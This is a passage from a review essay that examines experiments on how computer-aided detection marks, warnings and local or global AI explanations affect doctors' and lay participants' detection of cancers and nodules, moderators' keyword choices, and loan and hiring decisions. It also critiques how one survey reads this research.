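A missing highlight is easier to overlook than a wrong verdict, so the results for verdicts may not carry over to highlighting systems. *The message matters* (2024) describes experiments on finding cancers in which the aid displayed a message instead of drawing a box. In some experiments, the message appeared only when the aid suspected a cancer. In others, every image had a message saying either that the aid suspected a cancer or that there was none. People were more likely to miss a cancer if the aid had given no message or a negative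 one. They depended on the aid more when every image had a message, which suggests that a negative message is more misleading than no message.

*Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2012) tested whether feedback helps doctors use the marks that detection software draws. Five trainee radiologists and one radiologist with more than 15 years' experience read chest X-rays of 140 patients, 56 of whom had a single nodule confirmed by CT scan. They judged each patient's X-rays without help, then looked at the software's circles and could change their answer. The software circled 32 of the 56 nodules and drew 260 circles where there was no nodule.

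The doctors read the cases in four sets of 35. After each set, a researcher went through every case with them and discussed where the nodule was, which circles were right and how the doctors had responded. De Boo and colleagues hoped this would teach doctors to tell true circles from false ones.

| | First two sets | Last two sets |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules found before seeing the circles | 65% | 70% |
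| Nodules found after seeing the circles | 66% | 70% |
| Nodules found if doctors had kept all their first findings | 69% | 71% |
| Healthy patients cleared before seeing the circles | 79% | 74% |
| Healthy patients cleared after seeing the circles | 80% | 77% |

None of the improvements was statistically significant. The doctors found slightly more nodules in the later sets, but the increase was just as large in their readings before they saw the circles, so they had not learned to use the software better. They also cleared fewer healthy patients, which suggests that they had become more willing to report something.

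Feedback did not change how often the doctors believed the software when it was right. They dismissed 16 correct circles in the first two sets and 16 in the last two, mostly around faint nodules. They accepted 10 false circles in the first two sets and 6 in the last two, a difference that could be due to chance.

De Boo and colleagues do not report how many of the 24 uncircled nodules the doctors found, but the third row of the table gives a hint. In the first two sets, doctors would have found about 3% more of the nodules (about five of 168 readings) if they had kept all their first findings. They presumably dropped these nodules because the software had not circled them. In the last two sets, they lost about 1%, or two readings. The feedback may have taught doctors not to treat a missing circle as evidence against their own finding, but the numbers are much too small to tell.

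Nobody described the software's weaknesses to the doctors. They would have had to work out from individual cases that it circled every conspicuous nodule but only 22% of the faintest ones. A summary after each set might have taught them more.

Longer training may also help. De Boo and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers who trained with marks for four weeks got better at both detecting cancers and clearing healthy women. In CT scans of the colon, one day of training was enough to raise sensitivity, but readers took longer and made more false alarms. De Boo and colleagues suggest that people learn faster when the targets are easy to recognise once someone points to them, as growths in the colon usually are.

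### Warnings about boxes on mammograms

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) is the study that did measure unmarked targets. Each of its three experiments had 40 participants with no medical training. The researchers prepared the mammograms and trained the participants as in Kunar's other experiments. Of the mammograms with cancer, 60% had a red box around the cancer, 20% had the box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box.

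Before they started, half of the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read a warning. In the first experiment, the warning was mild and said that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. In the other two, it said that the boxes were often incorrect, that people who relied on them failed to search properly, and that participants should ignore them. The table compares people who read the warning with people who read the praise.

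| | Mild warning, target on 50% of images | Strong warning, target on 50% | Strong warning, target on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses when the box was in the wrong place | no difference | fewer | no difference |
| Misses when there was no box | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| Misses when the box was right | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| False alarms on healthy images with a box | no difference | fewer | fewer |

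The strong warning made people better at rejecting false boxes, and in one experiment it also helped them find cancers outside a misplaced box. The evidence that it reduced missed cancers is weak. The researchers calculated that the data are only about twice as likely if the warning had an effect as if it had none. The reduction also did not appear when cancers were rarer, and they are rarer still in real screening.

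The warning never significantly reduced misses on images without a box. A likely reason is that people can act on a warning to ignore the boxes only when they see one. For example, if a box surrounds healthy tissue, they can ignore it and look elsewhere.

The experiments could not show whether a warning is better than saying nothing, because every participant read either a warning or praise. Some of the difference may have arisen because the praise encouraged people to rely on the boxes. The strong warning also told people what to do, so its information alone might have had less effect.

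Participants who had read the instruction to ignore the boxes still found more cancers when the box was right than when it was wrong or missing, so they did not ignore the boxes. This let them keep the benefit of correct boxes, but it also shows how hard it is to counteract a mark with a written instruction given beforehand.

The strong warning did not make people search for longer. In the experiment where it reduced misses, people who read the warning took 1.6 seconds on average to answer, while people who read the praise took 1.7 seconds. Both groups had ten seconds for each image.

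## Experiments comparing local and global explanations

Cabrera et al. and Mozannar et al. told people how well an AI performs on particular kinds of cases. In most experiments that compare global explanations with local ones, "global" means something else, such as a typical X-ray or a list of the words that a model relies on. The results of these experiments conflict, and the conflict is hard to interpret because people saw different things in each.

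### Boxes and typical examples on chest X-rays

In 2022, researchers ran an online experiment with 220 physicians in the United States, including 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays. For each case, they read a short note about the patient and opened the X-ray before seeing a suggested diagnosis, supposedly from an AI, with a confidence between 65% and 94%. They could accept, edit or reject the suggestion.

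Radiologists had in fact prepared the suggestions, which let the researchers decide when the advice would be wrong. Each physician received correct advice on six X-rays and incorrect advice on two.

Every suggestion came with an explanation. One group saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis, which the researchers called a local explanation. The other group saw a second X-ray that was typical of the suggested diagnosis, with a text explaining that the AI had found the two images similar. The researchers called this a global explanation because it conveys how the AI works in general, which is by comparing each new image with typical ones.

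The table shows how often physicians reached the right diagnosis overall and on two of the eight X-rays. In a hiatus hernia, the stomach bulges up into the chest.

| X-ray and advice | Right with boxes | Right with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, correct advice | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| All eight, incorrect advice | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Rib fracture, correct advice | 45 of 70 (64%) | 42 of 91 (46%) |
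| Hiatus hernia, correct advice | 71 of 73 (97%) | 78 of 97 (80%) |
| Hiatus hernia, advice "normal" | 5 of 23 (22%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

Physicians did significantly better with boxes when the advice was correct. There was no evidence of a difference when the advice was incorrect, but the experiment had far fewer such readings and could have missed an effect.

About half of the advantage came from the rib fracture and the hernia. On the other six X-rays, physicians given correct advice were right in 96.6% of readings with boxes and 92.9% of readings with typical examples. A likely reason is that a rib fracture is small, and a box shows the physician where it is. A physician given a picture of another patient's fracture still has to find the one in the X-ray.

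The last row of the table comes closest to a miss, because the advice called an abnormal X-ray normal. Only 10 of 48 physicians gave the right diagnosis, although all of them could examine the X-ray before they saw the advice. Everyone received advice on every X-ray, so the experiment can't show how many would have recognised the hernia on their own. Everyone also received an explanation, so the results don't show whether either kind of explanation is better than advice alone.

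The benefit of boxes also depended on the stated confidence and on whether the reader was a radiologist. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes only at low confidence, and the other physicians did better with them only at high confidence. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence swayed the less expert physicians, while radiologists distrusted typical examples shown with low confidence. But the boxes were also tighter and the examples more classic at high confidence, so the stated percentage alone may not have caused the difference.

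### A measure of quick agreement

Physicians considered the advice for about 19 seconds when it came with boxes and about 23 seconds when it came with a typical example. The researchers combined this time with the physician's decision in a measure they called simple trust. In simplified form, it is

simple trust = agreement with the advice / seconds spent considering it

where agreement is positive if the physician's diagnosis moves towards the advice and negative if it moves away. A physician who fully accepts the advice after 10 seconds would score 100/10, or 10. One who accepts it after 50 seconds would score 2, and one who rejects it outright after 10 seconds would score −10. A high score therefore means quick agreement, which the researchers interpret as relying on the advice without verifying it.

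Simple trust was higher with boxes than with typical examples, whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians did not seem to notice the effect, since their confidence in their diagnoses and their ratings of the advice did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

Faster checking does not seem to explain the physicians' quick agreement, because it should also have led those with boxes to reject more of the wrong advice, and they did not. Fok and Weld's theory predicts that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easy to verify, but a box only shows the physician where to look. Some physicians with boxes probably checked less. Others may have checked the wrong thing, because a box around a pale area lets a physician confirm that the area is pale, but not that the cause is pneumonia.

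### Why a typical example does not show what the AI misses

The typical example depends on the AI's diagnosis. If such an AI missed a nodule and classified the X-ray as normal, its typical example would be another normal X-ray, which would give the physician no reason to look for nodules.

A collection of typical examples for every diagnosis would show physicians what the AI looks for, but not how often it finds each one. Makers' lists of targets have the same limitation.

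Typical examples are also a poor guide to what an AI will miss, because the targets it misses are often untypical. The program tested by Toda and colleagues often missed obscure lesions, and a picture of a distinct lesion would not have warned doctors about this. Pictures of lesions the program had missed might have warned them, but those would be a behaviour description in pictures.

### Choosing when to trust a model on text

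In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested a global explanation, which covers a whole model. They studied content moderation, the removal of abusive comments from websites. Moderators can't read every comment, so the researchers let people choose keywords to decide in advance when to trust a model that detects toxic comments. The software reported a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the model predicted that it was toxic.

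One part of the model picks out words from the comment, and the other makes the prediction from those words alone. As a local explanation, the software highlighted these words in every comment that the model classified as toxic. As a global explanation, it listed the 15 words that the model picked out most often across all the comments. Most were insults and swear words, but the list also included "you" and "your".

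The researchers recruited 240 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half of them chose keywords for comments from Wikipedia, which resembled the model's training data, and half for comments from Reddit, a discussion website, which did not. Within each half, the workers used one of four versions of the software:

- a search tool without the model, in which the keywords alone decided what to report
- the search tool with the model's predictions
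- the predictions with highlighted words
- the predictions with highlighted words and the list of 15 words

The list always appeared with the highlights, so the experiment shows what a global explanation adds to a local one, but not which works better alone.

Lai and colleagues judged the keywords mainly by their precision, here the share of reported comments that were toxic. They calculated both the average precision of the individual keywords and the precision of each person's keywords as a set. For example, if one keyword reports 100 comments, of which 80 are toxic, and another reports 400 different comments, of which 200 are toxic, the average precision is (80% + 50%)/2, or 65%, but the precision of the set is 280/500, or 56%. A common but unreliable keyword lowers the precision of the set more than it lowers the average.

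On both websites, even these untrained workers chose keywords that made the reports more precise than the model's own predictions. The explanations did not increase precision further. On Wikipedia comments, the three versions with the model did equally well, and all did better than keywords without the model.

On Reddit, average precision was about the same in all four versions, but people chose less precise sets of keywords with the list than with predictions alone or without the model. People who saw the list probably added some common words that also appear in many harmless comments.

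The list did save time. People who saw it came up with more keywords per minute than people who saw only the predictions, and many more of their keywords were on the list. They seem to have treated the list as a set of suggestions.

Lai and colleagues suggest that the list led people to one common swear word that often appears in harmless Reddit comments. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw only the predictions chose the same word equally often (58.6% in both groups). Other words on the list may have contributed. For only six of the 15 words, the model was more precise on Reddit comments containing the word than on Reddit comments overall.

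To choose good keywords, people needed to know which words mark the model's most reliable predictions, and these are not necessarily the words it relies on most. The researchers had calculated the model's precision on comments containing each word. Those figures would have given people a behaviour description, but no group saw them. Real moderators often wouldn't have such figures either, because somebody must first label many comments.

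### Experiments with tables of data

Other comparisons use structured data, such as the details in a loan application. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) studied several kinds of explanation for an AI's predictions. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, the global explanation gave the weight of each variable in the model as a whole, while a local one gave each variable's contribution to a single prediction. They report that the global explanation helped people understand the model, raised their trust in it and kept them from trusting it too much.

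Ahn and colleagues (2024) studied how explanations and feedback on results affect trust in AI. Ziadeh and Knoche report that global explanations in this study increased people's workload without improving their performance but do not say what the explanations consisted of.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two of their own experiments. In one, 146 people decided on loan applications, and in the other, 96 screened job applicants. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The local explanation listed how much each detail of the application contributed to the recommendation. The explanation they called global consisted of rules in the loan experiment, and of rules or summaries of the model's behaviour in the job experiment.

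When the AI was right, people with local explanations had about one and a half times the odds of deciding correctly. High confidence nearly tripled the odds. In the chest X-ray experiment, the local explanation also did better when the advice was correct.

The results are less clear for wrong recommendations that came with low confidence. Cau and Spano divided people by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard. People with low scores copied the AI's mistakes less often with local explanations than with global ones, while people with high scores copied them more often. The researchers suggest that people who enjoy thinking may find reasons to justify a wrong recommendation. But this analysis used only 133 decisions, and the reversal was only just statistically significant.

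The loan experiment also shows how loosely researchers use the word "global". Its rules came from Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the recommendation for a particular case would stay the same even if other details changed. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) groups anchors with local explanations.

### How Ziadeh and Knoche explain the conflict

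Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the conflicting results to the kind of task. They say global explanations help with data-driven tasks because people can't easily see how a prediction follows from a table of variables. The studies that found no benefit used information-driven tasks, in which people could check the AI's answer by reading the text.

The account depends on four studies. Wang and Yin and Dodge and colleagues (2019) represent the successes, and Lai and colleagues and Ahn and colleagues the failures. According to the survey's text, both failures involved information-driven tasks that were also prognostic, meaning that people had to predict the future. The survey's own table classifies them differently:

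| Study | Data, according to the text | Data, according to the table | Task, according to the text | Task, according to the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | text or images | text or images | prognostic | diagnostic |
| Ahn and colleagues | text or images | structured variables | prognostic | prognostic |

A diagnostic task concerns the past or present. The table is right about Lai and colleagues, since judging whether a comment is toxic concerns the comment as it stands. If it is also right about Ahn and colleagues, their study contradicts the account, because the task was data-driven and global explanations did not help. That leaves one information-driven study, in which people chose keywords for thousands of comments rather than checking individual answers.

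Ziadeh and Knoche also say that global explanations increased workload in both failures. Lai and colleagues found no significant differences in how demanding or stressful people found the task. People tended to report slightly more effort with the list on Wikipedia comments, but not on Reddit.

The evidence for the successes is no stronger. The survey describes Wang and Yin's study in one part as an example of global explanations that improved understanding and trust, and in another as an example of feature weights and model cards that had no effect. The study included one diagnostic and one prognostic task, so the explanations may have worked in one and not the other, but the survey does not say so.

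Ziadeh and Knoche report that Dodge and colleagues found that model cards increased trust and reduced automation bias. But Dodge and colleagues published their study in March 2019, only two months after the conference paper in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards, so they are unlikely to have tested cards in that format. According to its title, the study examines how explanations affect judgements of fairness.

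Ziadeh and Knoche cite Wang and Yin again for the claim that experts rely more on global explanations than on local ones. But elsewhere they describe that study's participants as Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it, so the study can't show what a radiologist wants.

Even if the account were correct, it would be evidence against the survey's advice. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend global explanations for information-driven tasks, but they also say that global explanations showed no effect in those tasks.

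### Separating how the AI works from what it gets wrong

The two passages largely agree if they are about different kinds of explanation. The explanations that failed include a list of words that a model relies on, while the recommendation is to tell people what the AI will probably miss. Such a list may not help moderators even if doctors benefit from a warning that the AI will probably miss rib fractures.

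This distinction does not explain why the experiments disagree. According to the survey, Wang and Yin tested explanations of model logic. Lai and colleagues did too, yet one study counts as a success and the other as a failure. Cau and Spano also mostly tested explanations of model logic, although some of their summaries for job applicants may have been closer to behaviour descriptions.

Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Ziadeh and Knoche list better understanding and more appropriate trust as benefits, while the failures concern workload and performance. People can understand a model better without making better decisions, so these results may not conflict. Someone who learns that a loan model weighs income heavily understands it better, but may still not know which of its recommendations are wrong.

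The experiments on behaviour descriptions by Cabrera and colleagues and by Mozannar and colleagues had mixed results too. None of these experiments had two groups do the same task, one with an account of how the AI works and the other with a description of what it gets wrong. Comparing results across experiments provides weak evidence because the tasks, the participants and the accuracy of the AI also differ.

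The distinction therefore means that the negative results don't count against the recommendation, though it doesn't support the recommendation itself. For the same reason, the positive results don't support it either. If Wang and Yin's participants benefited from seeing the weights of variables, that is no reason to expect doctors to find more unmarked nodules after reading about a program's misses.

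### What the larger reviews add

Haag's meta-analysis combines 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose between options with or without an AI's help. It measures effects in standard deviations, dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores.

AI advice with explanations raised performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with AI advice alone, so most of the improvement seems to come from the advice. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the explanations would add about 1.4 points.

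Even the small gain may be an overestimate. In studies with a low risk of bias, explanations added 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero. In studies with a high risk, for example because the researchers did not describe how they assigned people to groups, they added 0.28.

Haag also compared three kinds of explanation. Explanations based on feature importance added 0.11, and those based on similar examples added 0.07. Counterfactuals, which state what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, made a difference of −0.02. These effects did not differ significantly from one another. The meta-analysis does not compare local with global explanations, and its feature-importance group includes both.

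On this evidence, a designer shouldn't expect much from explaining an AI's logic, whether for one case or for the whole model. But we can't infer much about behaviour descriptions from the small average effect, because Haag included only the three kinds of explanation above, and only if people saw them while doing the task. This excludes a warning about misses given in a manual or a training session. The chest X-ray experiment would not have qualified either, because it had no group without explanations.

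An average can also hide the difference between right and wrong advice, which matters most to users of highlighting systems. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) examines this difference in a review of 68 experiments on saliency maps. Of the 47 experiments that compared maps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect in at least one comparison. The counts overlap because some experiments had mixed results. Both this paper and its 2025 journal version conclude that maps can help but often make no difference or do harm.

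Müller separates tasks about the image, such as deciding whether a patient has a disease, from tasks about the AI, such as working out whether it relies on an irrelevant detail. In tasks about the AI, maps helped mostly when the AI was wrong, because people could see that it had used the wrong part of the image. In tasks about the image, maps helped only when the AI was right. Doctors do tasks about the image, so maps tend not to help them when the AI is wrong, which is when they most need help. Similarly, in the chest X-ray experiment, boxes did better than typical examples only when the advice was correct.

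In most of the experiments in Müller's review that compared saliency maps with examples or typical images, people did worse with the maps, but the physicians did better with boxes than with typical examples. This may be because radiologists drew the boxes to fit the diagnosis, whereas the review includes only maps computed from real models. Computed maps can be diffuse or cover the wrong area, so physicians may do less well with boxes drawn by a real program.

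The review leaves out studies of global explanations alone, but it describes two studies in which AI specialists used prototype tools with both global and local explanations. The specialists used global explanations to see what influenced the correct predictions, which were the majority, and saliency maps to understand the errors. As with D-RISE's maps of missed objects, using saliency maps this way helps only people who already know where the model went wrong.

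Müller suggests that maps would be most useful for finding a target, because people then need to know where to look, and cites older research in which correct highlighting consistently improved performance. The review excluded studies of target detection because they did not separate the benefit of the map from that of the AI's answer, but in a highlighting system the mark and the answer are the same thing. The review's discouraging results for image tasks are therefore weak evidence about whether highlights help people find targets. In the older research, as in the breast screening experiments, people missed more targets when the highlighting was wrong.
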